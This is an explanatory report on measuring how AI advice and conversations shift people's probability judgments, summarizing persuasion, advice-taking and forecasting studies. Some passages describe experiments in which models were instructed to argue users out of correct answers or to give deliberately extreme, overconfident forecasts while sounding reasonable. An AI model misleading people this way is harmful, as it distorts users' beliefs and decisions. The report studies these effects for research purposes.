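# How much conversations with AI change people's probability judgments on contested questions

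## How a change in someone's probability is measured

Psychologists, economists and political scientists run experiments to measure how much chatbots can change people's beliefs on disputed questions, such as whether a conspiracy was real, whether a policy would work, or how likely some disaster is. Researchers usually ask a person for a probability, let the person talk with an AI system or read its advice, and then ask for the probability again.

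The same change in someone's probability can look large or small depending on which measure researchers report. Suppose a person gives a 20% chance that a certain bill will become law this year. An AI system puts the chance at 60% and explains why. The person then revises their estimate to 35%.

### Probabilities, confidence ratings and attitudes

A probability judgment is a stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a claim is true or an event will happen. If someone's judgments are well calibrated, about one in five of the things they rate at 20% will turn out to be true. These judgments also affect decisions. If a conversation with an AI raises someone's probability that a bill will pass from 20% to 35%, a ticket that pays $10 if the bill passes is worth $2 to them before the conversation and $3.50 after it.

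Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected probability judgments in this strict sense for *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP means "data-generating process", whatever produces a piece of information). Their 377 participants, all US residents, each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Every photograph had a correct answer, and accuracy affected pay.

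Most persuasion studies ask for something looser than a probability. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and used a language model to condense it into one statement. People then rated their confidence that the statement was true on a slider from 0% ("Definitely false") through 50% ("Uncertain") to 100% ("Definitely true"). This comes close to a probability, since the statement is either true or false, but someone who picks 50 may mean that they have no idea rather than that the chances are even. The wording of the statement can also distort the result. If it includes the person's own evidence for the theory, the rating may fall because one piece of that evidence was discredited, even though the person still believes the theory. When Costello and colleagues left the personal evidence out of the statement, confidence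 fell about as much.

An attitude rating is a person's stated agreement with a policy or liking for a candidate, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who rates a carbon tax at 20 is not giving a 20% chance of anything, even though the answer looks the same on the screen as a probability. If the rating rises to 35, the person may have learned that the tax works better than they thought, or may have come to care more about the climate. Attitudes are worth studying because they bear on how people vote, but no later event can show that a rating of 35 was more accurate than one of 20.

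The research literature mixes different kinds of measures. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven studies, which between them used attitude change, intentions, compliance, policy support and how effective people thought a message was as stand-ins for a change in belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which participants gave three kinds of answer, none of them a probability: some rated a public policy, others divided a hypothetical $1,000 between two investment funds, and others stated a preference between two fictitious food supplements.

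### The same move on different measures

The simplest measure is the point shift, the second answer minus the first, which here is 15 percentage points. Some researchers attach a sign to it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) uses a score from −100 to +100, where a positive value means a move toward the AI's position.

To compare results across different scales, researchers often divide the average shift by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. A 15-point shift is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations in a group with a standard deviation of 30 points, but the same shift is an effect of 1.0 in a group with a standard deviation of 15. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, confidence in the conspiracy statement fell by 10.9 points on average after a standard dialogue. The standard deviation was 15.6 points before the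 dialogue and 24.6 after it. Dividing by the average of the two gives the published effect of 0.54, while dividing by the initial standard deviation would give 0.70. The initial standard deviation was small partly because the study admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, so all the initial ratings were in the top half of the scale.

Weight on advice measures how far a person travels toward the adviser's number:

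weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the person in the example, the weight is (35 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.375. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Moving away from the advice gives a negative weight, which researchers commonly record as zero, and this raises the average. The formula can also give extreme values when the two estimates start close together. If the AI had said 22% and the person had gone from 20% to 25%, the weight would be 2.5.

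A more basic limit of weight on advice is that the adviser has to give a number. The AI Assistant in the face experiment gave only a direction, and a chatbot arguing a case in prose often gives no number. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that an open-ended conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice, and that a user may accept the argument but still decline the recommendation. Weight on advice therefore suits mainly experiments in which an AI gives only an estimate.

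Measuring a change in odds, rather than in percentage points, shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify it. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A move from 20% to 35% raises the odds from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, which is an increase by a factor of about 2.15. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The move is therefore justified if the AI's arguments were about 2.15 times as likely to be available in a world where the bill passes as in one where it fails.

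The log-odds shift is the logarithm of that factor, here 0.77 with natural logarithms. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so two independent pieces of evidence of this strength would add up to a shift of 1.53. Equal moves in points can be very unequal on this scale:

| Move | Point shift | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 16% | 15 | 18.9 | 2.94 |
| 20% to 35% | 15 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
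| 50% to 65% | 15 | 1.86 | 0.62 |

Someone who goes from 1% to 16% treats the conversation as roughly nine times stronger evidence than someone who goes from 20% to 35%. For claims that most people think very unlikely, a shift that looks modest in percentage points can therefore be a large change in belief.

In the face experiment, Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI announced "Over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and "Under 21" for about 70% of those who were under, so it wrongly announced "Over 21" for about 30% of the younger group. An "Over 21" message should therefore multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 83/30, or 2.8, which would raise a probability of 2.5% to between 6% and 7%. But when the AI contradicted participants who began at 10% or below, their average probability rose from 2.5% to 31.8%, multiplying the odds by about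 18. Those who began between 40% and 50% moved only about 8 points, although a factor of 2.8 would have justified more than 20. Participants who knew nothing about the AI's record updated in much the same way.

The large moves away from near-certain first answers may have been sensible. Participants' first answers fell on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so many of the near-certain ones deserved less confidence. The calculation shows how much evidential weight people in effect gave to a four-word message, but whether they were wrong to do so depends on how good their first answers were.

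Log-odds have practical drawbacks too. They are negative infinity at 0% and positive infinity at 100%, so a single participant who answers "100%" breaks the calculation unless the researchers trim the extremes. A change in log-odds can also be confused with the odds ratio between two groups that many papers report, for example the odds that a participant changes sides after talking to an AI divided by the odds after reading a leaflet. That ratio compares how often something happens in each group and doesn't measure how far any one person's odds moved.

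### Whether the move made the person more accurate

None of these measures shows whether the person ended up better informed. To judge that, researchers need to know what happened. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

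| | Before (20%) | After (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.64 | 0.4225 |
| The bill fails | 0.04 | 0.1225 |

Suppose a person raises their estimate of the chance that a bill will pass from 20% to 35% after talking with an AI. If the bill passes, their Brier score, which is the squared error of the estimate, improves by 0.2175. If it fails, the score worsens by 0.0825. The change improves the score on average if the true chance of passage is above 27.5%, the midpoint of the two estimates. Because one outcome gives very little evidence about the quality of the advice, researchers average the score over many questions.

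The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a person believes the bill has a 35% chance of passing and reports some probability *r*. Their expected score is 0.35(1 − *r*)² + 0.65*r*², which is lowest, at 0.2275, when *r* is 0.35. Reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.25, and reporting 60% gives 0.29. If the rule used the plain difference instead of the squared difference, the expected score would be 0.35(1 − *r*) + 0.65*r*, or 0.35 + 0.30*r*. The person would then do best by reporting 0%, despite believing 35%.

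Paying participants for accuracy can also distort their answers, because people who dislike risk may shade them toward 50% to avoid a very bad payout. Kovach and colleagues addressed this with a binarized scoring rule, under which accuracy determines the *chance* of winning a fixed bonus, in their case $6. They picked one answer at random to count, and it was equally likely to be a first answer or a revised one. If only revised answers had counted, participants would have had no reason to take care over their first answers, and careless first answers make the later shift hard to interpret. The researchers told participants that honest answers gave the best chance of the bonus, but did not explain the formula beforehand because earlier research had found that detailed explanations of such rules can make people report less truthfully.

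### Why a before-and-after change needs a control group

People's answers to the same question vary from one moment to the next. If a study admits only people who gave a high answer, some of them will have answered high by chance, and their next answer will tend to be lower even if nothing happens in between. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, a study of strong believers will show some apparent persuasion even if the AI has no effect.

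To isolate the effect of a conversation, researchers randomly assign some people from the same pool to a control group that gets no persuasion. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who discussed their conspiracy theory with an AI lowered their belief in it by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. People in the control group talked with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs, and their belief in their own theory fell by 1.4 points. The effect of the conversation is the difference, about 13 points.

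An unrelated chat is a better control than no chat. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports an experiment on whether chatbots shift people's views on policy proposals, half of them about how chatbots should deal with people. Simply using a chatbot might change someone's mind on such questions, so the control group also used one, to talk about travel. Other studies compare the AI with another form of persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the comparison group read cards with arguments about the same topic. Finding no difference there would mean that the AI persuaded people about as well as the cards did, not that it had no influence.

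Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only as long as people stay in the study. Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of the participants in their dialogue group and 2.4% of the control group before the final rating. If the people who left were those the AI had annoyed, the measured effect would be too large. The researchers repeated the analysis, counting every dropout's rating as unchanged, and the effect was still 12.5 points.

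A control group does less to guard against demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer to please them. Participants who have just read three messages arguing against a conspiracy theory can easily guess which way their second rating is supposed to move, while those who chatted about cats cannot. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt (2018) estimated how large these effects might be by deliberately hinting to participants what the researchers wanted. Across 11 standard tasks, the estimated limits on the distortion averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is about 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.6 points and about 4 points on one with a standard deviation of 30. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the impact is probably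 limited. Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain a 13-point effect, but they could explain a 3-point one.

Costello and colleagues have some direct evidence on whether eagerness to please explains the fall in reported belief. They told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, which should have made the fall larger if eagerness to please had produced it. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 points in the group without the warning. The check is helpful but incomplete, since people without the warning may have guessed the aim anyway.

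Asking the same question twice might also change the answer, because some people like to appear consistent and will stick to a number they have already given. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by running six well-known survey experiments with 13,163 US adults across three samples. They randomly assigned participants to give their opinion either once, after reading the material, or twice, before and after reading it. Asking twice gave a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In one sample, learning that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 8.9 points among people who answered once and by 6.5 points among people who answered twice.

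Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because a first answer removes so much noise. They cite earlier calculations that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 participants if each is asked once, and 200 to 600 if each is asked twice. Their experiments used short texts and changes of wording, so the amount of shrinkage may be different for AI conversations. If asking twice also shrinks effects there, before-and-after studies of chatbots slightly understate how much people's judgments change.

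Retention is the share of the immediate shift that remains at a later follow-up. If the person in the example says 29% two weeks later, 9 of the original 15 points remain, so retention is 60%. But opinions also drift without the conversation, for instance because of the news, so measuring retention also requires a control group. If the control group rose by 1 point at first and was 2 points above its starting level after two weeks, the conversation's effect was 14 points at first and 7 points later, so retention is 50%. This figure covers only the people who answer the follow-up. In an earlier experiment that Costello and colleagues re-analyzed, about 78% of each group did so some 12 days later. Retention is also unreliable when the first effect is small, because an error of one point is half of a 2-point effect.

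### Averages and null results

An average shift of 3 points can mean everybody moved by 3 points, or that one person in twenty moved by 60 and the rest did not move. The second is far more worrying if the claim is false and the people persuaded act on it. Opposite shifts can also cancel out. If conversations raise half the participants' probabilities by 15 points and lower the other half's by 15, the average shift is zero.

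In the face experiment, people moved an average of 7 points toward the AI's recommendation across 60,252 pairs of answers. That average combines 29-point moves by people who were almost sure a face was under 21 and heard the AI disagree with moves of less than one point by people who were already at least 90% sure of "over 21" and heard the AI agree. Average weight on advice can also hide differences between people. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, show that the weights tend to form three clusters: people who ignore the advice, people who adopt it completely, and people who land somewhere in between, so an average weight of 0.3 may describe hardly anyone. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response and complete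 adoption was fairly rare, but that responses varied widely between people and between studies.

Counting the people who cross the middle of the scale can show changes that an average hides. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 23.1% of those who began above 50 ended below 50 after the dialogue, compared with 1.5% of the control group. But such counts ignore the size of each change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* records a "flip" when someone who starts on the opposite side from the AI crosses 50, so a person who goes from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while the person in the example, who went from 20 to 35, would count as unchanged.

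When a study finds no clear effect, the useful figure is the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the treated group moves an average of 1 point more than the control group. With 50 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 9 points. With 800 in each, it runs from about −1 to 3. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger study rules out a shift of 8 points. This matters when someone cites a null result as evidence that a system is not dangerously persuasive.

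The conspiracy experiments include a null result of this kind. In one version, Costello and colleagues told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, and belief fell by about half a point more than in the standard version. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for the difference ran from 3.7 points less to 4.9 points more. The standard effect was 10.9 points, so the instruction to persuade is unlikely to account for half of it but could account for a third.

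## How far people move toward a number an AI gives them

In the simplest experiments on AI advice, the AI gives a single estimate or verdict and the person decides whether to revise their own. Because so little happens in these exchanges, researchers can compare how far people moved with how far they should have moved, which is rarely possible with conversations.

### A verdict from an AI of unknown reliability

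In the face experiment by Kovach and colleagues, the AI's verdicts came from an image-recognition model that estimates people's ages. The model judged 76% of the photographs correctly. The researchers randomly chose 188 participants to learn its error rates. No participant found out during the task whether their answers were right.

People gave the same probability both times in 78.6% of cases. Of the 377 participants, 32 never changed an answer and another 302 changed fewer than half of theirs. But the changes people did make were large. Ignoring direction, the average change across all cases was 7.8 points, which works out to about 36 points per changed answer.

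Bayes' rule gives no single correct revision for the participants who knew nothing about the AI. How far they should have moved depends on how reliable they thought it was, from not at all if they suspected it of guessing to nearly all the way if they thought it almost infallible. Kovach and colleagues point out that if any belief about reliability is allowed, Bayes' rule can justify any revision except a move away from exactly 0% or 100%. Participants did make such moves, though a person who drags a slider to 0% may just mean "very unlikely".

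Participants' own estimates of the AI's accuracy narrow the range. In a survey after the task, those without information guessed on average that it was right 67% of the time. If it were equally accurate for both age groups, an "Over 21" verdict would be about twice as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under 21 (67/33). A participant who put the chance that someone was over 21 at 45% should then raise it to about 62% after seeing that verdict. By this rough calculation, undecided people moved about half as far as their own opinion of the AI justified, or about 8 points.

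Even the participants who knew the AI's error rates didn't know how much its mistakes overlapped with their own. Applying those rates directly assumes that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. But both were looking at the same photograph, and a teenager who looks 30 will probably fool both. The more the AI's answer repeats what the participant has already seen, the smaller the correct revision is. The overlap seems to have been modest, since participants' first answers agreed with the AI in 62.5% of cases, compared with the roughly 56% that unrelated mistakes would have produced.

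A different rule describes the average revisions better than Bayes' rule does. Under this rule, people act as if they take "More likely Over 21" literally, as a statement that the chance is at least 50%, though Kovach and colleagues do not claim to know what people were thinking. People whose answer is already above 50% leave it there, and people below 50% go part of the way up to it. The best-fitting share of that distance is 56%, which takes someone from 10% to about 32% and someone from 40% to about 46%. This rule accounts for 91% of the predictable variation in the revisions, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule that lets people give too much or too little weight to the evidence. However, Kovach and colleagues estimate that the flexible Bayesian version fits about a third of participants better than a looser form of the literal rule does.

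If people do treat advice this way, they update too little when it agrees with them. For someone who already puts 70% on "Over 21" and hears "More likely Over 21", the AI's error rates would justify moving to about 87% if its mistakes were independent. But participants who were already above about 62% barely moved.

To study numerical advice, Kovach and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists saw an AI's probability that a patient had a condition such as pneumonia. There, too, the radiologists revised their answers most when fairly certain advice contradicted a near-certain first answer, and they gave the AI too little weight overall.

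### Weighing an AI against other advisers

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play city managers as a university course assignment and forecast quantities such as how many applications a grant program would receive. After a first forecast, participants saw a recommended number and then gave a final forecast. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance but attributed them to the company's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Participants estimated quantities rather than probabilities, but weight on advice (the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the adviser's number that the person covers) applies to both.

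For advice of this kind there is a simple benchmark. Suppose the person's forecast and the adviser's are both right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Bayes' rule then gives

weight on advice = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

where the error variance is the average squared error. With an equally accurate adviser a person should go halfway. If the adviser's typical error is half as large, its variance is a quarter as large, and the right weight is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A high weight is therefore no sign of gullibility in itself.

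Liu and Sinchaisri estimated the weights in two ways. They fitted a single weight to all the revisions together, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. They also calculated a weight for each round and averaged the results.

| Adviser shown alone | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
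| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The company's AI ranks first by one method and last by the other, so the experiment gives no good reason to think people trusted any of these advisers more than the rest. Each adviser also appeared alone in only two rounds, with different forecasting tasks and always in the same order. Vodrahalli and colleagues provide better evidence on the label, because they gave people identical advice and attributed it either to a human or to an AI. When Kovach and colleagues plotted those data, the revisions looked much the same under both labels.

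When participants in the city game saw both AIs at once, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the company's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Someone who first forecast 400 applications, then saw 500 from the company's AI and 600 from the personal AI, would end with a forecast of 493. Under the benchmark, these weights would be right if each AI were roughly as accurate as the participant. The fitted weights for each AI alone imply that participants treated it as more accurate than that, and combining them by Bayes' rule would leave only about 0.25 for the person's own forecast. People may hold on to their own view more firmly when they have more than one adviser, but with 69 participants and such wide intervals, the difference could easily be chance.

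Participants may also have given the AIs too little weight. In one set of rounds with both recommendations on screen, their final forecasts missed by 30.3 on average, while the midpoint of the two recommendations would have missed by 25.0 on average.

These weights describe advice that people have already seen, but even a small effort to get the advice can determine whether it has any influence. In ten other rounds, participants could get the personal AI's number only by typing a code within a few seconds. They got it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never got it.

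### When following the AI is a mistake

Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting an AI's wrong outputs or delegating to it when one should not. Under-reliance is the opposite, such as ignoring accurate recommendations. Both terms describe behavior, which can differ from how much people say they trust the system.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right can mislabel good decisions as over-reliance. A person who follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time will sometimes follow it into error, and each error would count as over-reliance even though following was the best policy. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. A person over-relies if that share is higher than it would be for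 a rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

They also distinguish relying on an AI too much from relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases. In 60 of them, which the person can recognize in advance, the AI is right 90% of the time. In the other 40 it is right 40% of the time, and whenever the AI is wrong the person is right. A person who follows the AI in the 60 and their own judgment in the 40 gets 78 correct answers, the best result available. Someone who always follows the AI over-relies on it and gets 70. Someone who follows it in 60 cases picked at random relies on it the right amount but gets only 54. In this example, failing to tell the cases apart loses 24 correct answers, three times as many as over-reliance does.

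Participants in the face experiment seem to have under-relied on the AI by this definition. Judging from the accuracy and agreement figures, the AI was right about 70% of the time when it and the participants disagreed. Seeing its verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 61.8% to 66.2%, but adopting every verdict would have raised it to about 76%. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because the uninformed group's average guess of it was not far off. People also can't use an overall accuracy rate to identify which photographs the AI is likely to get wrong.

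### Answers with facts, sources and a tone

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* describes an experiment that varied the tone of AI responses and the support they included. Its 304 US participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, read a short AI response to each, and judged them again. They gave a probability that each factual claim was true and an attitude rating for each opinion.

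Some responses contained one fact and one source, and others contained at least two of each along with statistics. Their tone was hedged ("might"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Participants moved toward the AI's position by an average of 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. They moved 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones, and the more detailed responses moved them about 4 points further. There was no control group, but for the opinions the AI took the participant's side half the time, so any general drift back toward the middle of the scale should roughly cancel out.

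*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* also sorts the cases by what happened to the person's position:

| Change after reading the response | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Already agreed with the AI and became surer | 28.7% |
| Disagreed and became less sure, without switching | 9.0% |
| No change | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

People made no change in 22.1% of cases, far below the 78.6% in the face experiment. A response with a fact and a source gives people more information than a four-word verdict, and judging 24 statements is less tedious than judging 160 faces. The tasks differ in too many ways to say how much each of these differences mattered.

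Misunderstanding explains some of the cases in which people moved away from the AI's position. Participants misread which side the AI was on about 10% of the time, and the rate of moving away falls from 19.3% to 12.2% when it is based on the side they thought the AI took. Moving away was also more common after hedged responses (22.7%) than after neutral ones (17.6%).

The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this, and the share of these claims they judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Because the AI gave no false answers, the experiment cannot show over-reliance on them, but it does suggest that hedging makes people rely too little on true ones. The researchers had assigned the tone at random, so hedging was unrelated to accuracy. If an AI hedged more when it was more likely to be wrong, it would be sensible to give its hedged answers less weight.

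The results of the two experiments also differ on who moves most. In the face experiment, the largest revisions came from people who were nearly certain before the AI contradicted them, whereas here people with strong initial beliefs moved less. One possible reason is that participants typically took about four seconds to judge a face, and certainty reached that quickly may be easy to give up. People who are certain about a historical fact or a moral question more often have reasons for it.

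### One answer compared with a conversation

In all these experiments, people received one ready-made answer and couldn't ask for reasons or raise objections. They gave their own second answer within moments, so the experiments didn't measure whether any change lasted.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a bare answer with a conversation. In one experiment, 420 undergraduates answered reasoning questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and an AI then gave advice on five of them. On the last of the five, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of (average confidence was 95%). Some students saw only a line stating that the wrong answer was correct, while others chatted with the AI for up to five minutes. The single line persuaded 17% of students and moved average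 confidence 20 points toward the wrong answer. The conversation persuaded 42% and moved average confidence 39 points.

Students who saw only the single line learned to discount a bad adviser only if they found out the right answers along the way. With that feedback, the AI's final wrong answer persuaded 25% of students whose AI had been right four times before and 6% of those whose AI had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People who ask a chatbot about a contested question seldom get such feedback quickly, and sometimes never get it.

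Unlike the single line, the conversations contained arguments, so the comparison does not show that back-and-forth was what made them more persuasive. A written paragraph making the same case might have had much of the same effect. Still, the comparison suggests that weights measured with bare numbers and verdicts will understate how far a chatbot can move people when it also argues for its answer.

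## Forecasters given a sound AI assistant or a flawed one

People who ask a chatbot about the future usually get reasons along with a number, and nobody can check the answer yet. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether such help makes forecasts more accurate, and whether it still does when the AI is told to forecast badly.

On November 21, 2023, 991 people from an online recruitment site forecast six quantities that nobody would know until the end of December. These included bitcoin's "hash rate", the computing power that keeps the currency's network running, and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. Participants did not forecast probabilities, and they gave only one forecast per question, with the assistant open beside them. The experiment therefore shows whether people ended up closer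 to the truth, but not how much the AI changed anyone's forecast.

Every participant got a link to a chat page that looked like ChatGPT and had to use it at least once. For two of the three groups, the page ran on GPT-4 Turbo without internet access. OpenAI had released that model two weeks earlier. In one group, the researchers told the model to act as a "superforecaster", the term for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It had to start from how often similar things had happened before, adjust for the case at hand, weigh the arguments on both sides, and give a best estimate with a range. In the other group, they told the model to ignore past trends, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty, and make all this sound reasonable. It had to include a number in every forecast, but the researchers did not choose a wrong answer for it to defend. The control group got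 DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, which was instructed not to forecast.

Schoenegger and colleagues scored each forecast by its absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the true value, so lower scores are better. For quantities, people do best under this score by giving the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. To put questions with different units, such as rubles and refugees, on one scale, the researchers reduced the most extreme errors, divided the rest by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, and capped very large scores.

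They also asked each GPT-4 Turbo assistant to make a forecast on its own. The table shows how far those forecasts were above or below the true value, followed by the participants' average error scores.

| Question | Sound AI alone | Flawed AI alone | People, control | People, sound AI | People, flawed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
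| Mediterranean arrivals | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights on December 31 | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers on the preprint server arXiv | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The sound assistant forecast better than the flawed one on all six questions, but people forecast about equally well with either. Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the sound assistant and 28% lower with the flawed one. The difference of 0.04 was not significant (p = .391), and its 95% interval ran from 0.03 in favor of the sound assistant to 0.11 in favor of the flawed one.

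### One question out of six

The near-tie depends on the bitcoin question, about hash rate. On the other five questions, the error scores of people with the sound assistant total 0.38 less than those of people with the flawed one, but on the bitcoin question they are 0.63 higher. The net difference is 0.25 in favor of the flawed assistant, or an average of 0.04 per question. Without the bitcoin question, Schoenegger and colleagues found gains of 41% with the sound assistant and 29% with the flawed one, and the difference became significant (p = .024).

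Many participants seem to have misunderstood the question and entered something like the price of a bitcoin in dollars, which is far smaller than the correct answer. People with the flawed assistant were at most half as likely to do this, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups. Oddly, the sound assistant didn't prevent the mistake, even though its own forecast was off by only a factor of about two. Perhaps people didn't ask it, or it gave the figure in a different unit.

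Dropping a question that so many people misread is defensible, but the researchers decided to try this only after seeing the data, and helping someone understand a question is part of what an assistant is for. The result also depends on which question is dropped. Dropping the one about Mediterranean arrivals instead increases the flawed assistant's lead from 0.04 to 0.12.

The published p-values account for chance differences between participants, but not between questions. A rough calculation that treats the six questions as a sample of those the researchers might have asked gives a much wider interval, from about 0.3 in favor of the sound assistant to about 0.4 in favor of the flawed one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that bad instructions do no harm, and only somewhat better evidence that good instructions help more.

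### How bad advice could have helped

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the discussion itself caused much of the effect. Discussing the future with a model that uses numbers and states its uncertainty may make people think harder about their own forecasts. This explanation fits the sound assistant better than the flawed one, which had instructions never to admit uncertainty.

The flawed assistant may also have passed on useful facts. Its instructions distorted its forecasts, but it could still explain what a hash rate is and estimate how many planes fly in a day. For a forecaster who doesn't know whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions, those facts could matter more than the bias.

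Or people may have moved toward a number that was wrong but closer to the truth than their own first guess. Suppose 100,000 flights will operate on a given day, and a person guesses 20,000. The AI forecasts 146,000, which is 46% too high, like the flawed assistant's forecast. If the person moves 40% of the way to that number, their estimate becomes 70,400 and their error falls from 80,000 to 29,600. Copying the AI's forecast would also reduce the error, to 46,000.

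Advice can help a person even when it is less accurate than their own guess, if the two err in opposite directions. The person's error then shrinks as long as the adviser's error is less than (2 − *w*)/*w* times their own, where *w* is the weight they give the advice. With a weight of 0.4, the adviser's error can be almost four times the person's. If both err in the same direction, advice helps only when the adviser is more accurate. The flawed assistant's own forecasts were too high on all six questions, so they would have been most useful to people who tended to guess too low, as many did on the hash rate.

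The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the control group's model was weaker and also gave no forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the study does not isolate the mechanism behind the gain. A cleaner test would record people's first guesses, then show one group only the AI's number, let another talk to the same model with the numbers withheld, and give a third no AI. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that AI help made people forecast worse than they would have alone, but they had no group without AI to check this.

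### Weaker forecasters and similar forecasts

Earlier studies of AI help in jobs such as customer support had found that the least skilled workers gained the most, and Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same in forecasting. Before the main task, participants answered three short probability questions, such as whether US gas prices would pass $4 by the end of the year, and guessed what others would say on average. The researchers used these answers to split the participants into a stronger and a weaker half.

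The stronger and weaker halves of the forecasters gained about equally. The estimated differences in benefit were 0.004 for the sound assistant and 0.001 for the flawed one, with a margin of error of about 0.12. That margin is more than half of the sound assistant's effect of 0.21, so a sizable difference remains possible. The split was also a poor measure of skill. In the control group, the stronger half beat the weaker half by only 0.06, which could easily be chance (p = .232), so comparing the halves can't show much about whether better or worse forecasters benefit more.

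A different worry is that people who consult the same AI will start to make the same mistakes. When many people forecast independently, their errors partly cancel, and the median forecast is usually better than most of the individual ones. Shared errors don't cancel. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore compared the error scores of the median forecasts in each group:

| Group | All six questions | Without the hash rate |
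|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Sound assistant | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Flawed assistant | 0.41 | 0.28 |

They concluded that the evidence was mixed, since the flawed assistant's group goes from best to worst when the bitcoin question is removed. The right-hand column also helps explain how bad advice could have raised average accuracy. On those five questions, individuals with the flawed assistant had a lower average error than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), even though their median forecast was worse. The advice may have stopped some people from giving wild answers while pulling many others away from the truth. Most of the flawed group's advantage came from having fewer errors at the cap, which supports this explanation. An organization that relies on the median, which wild answers hardly affect, could therefore get worse forecasts from such advice even if its members became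 more accurate on average.

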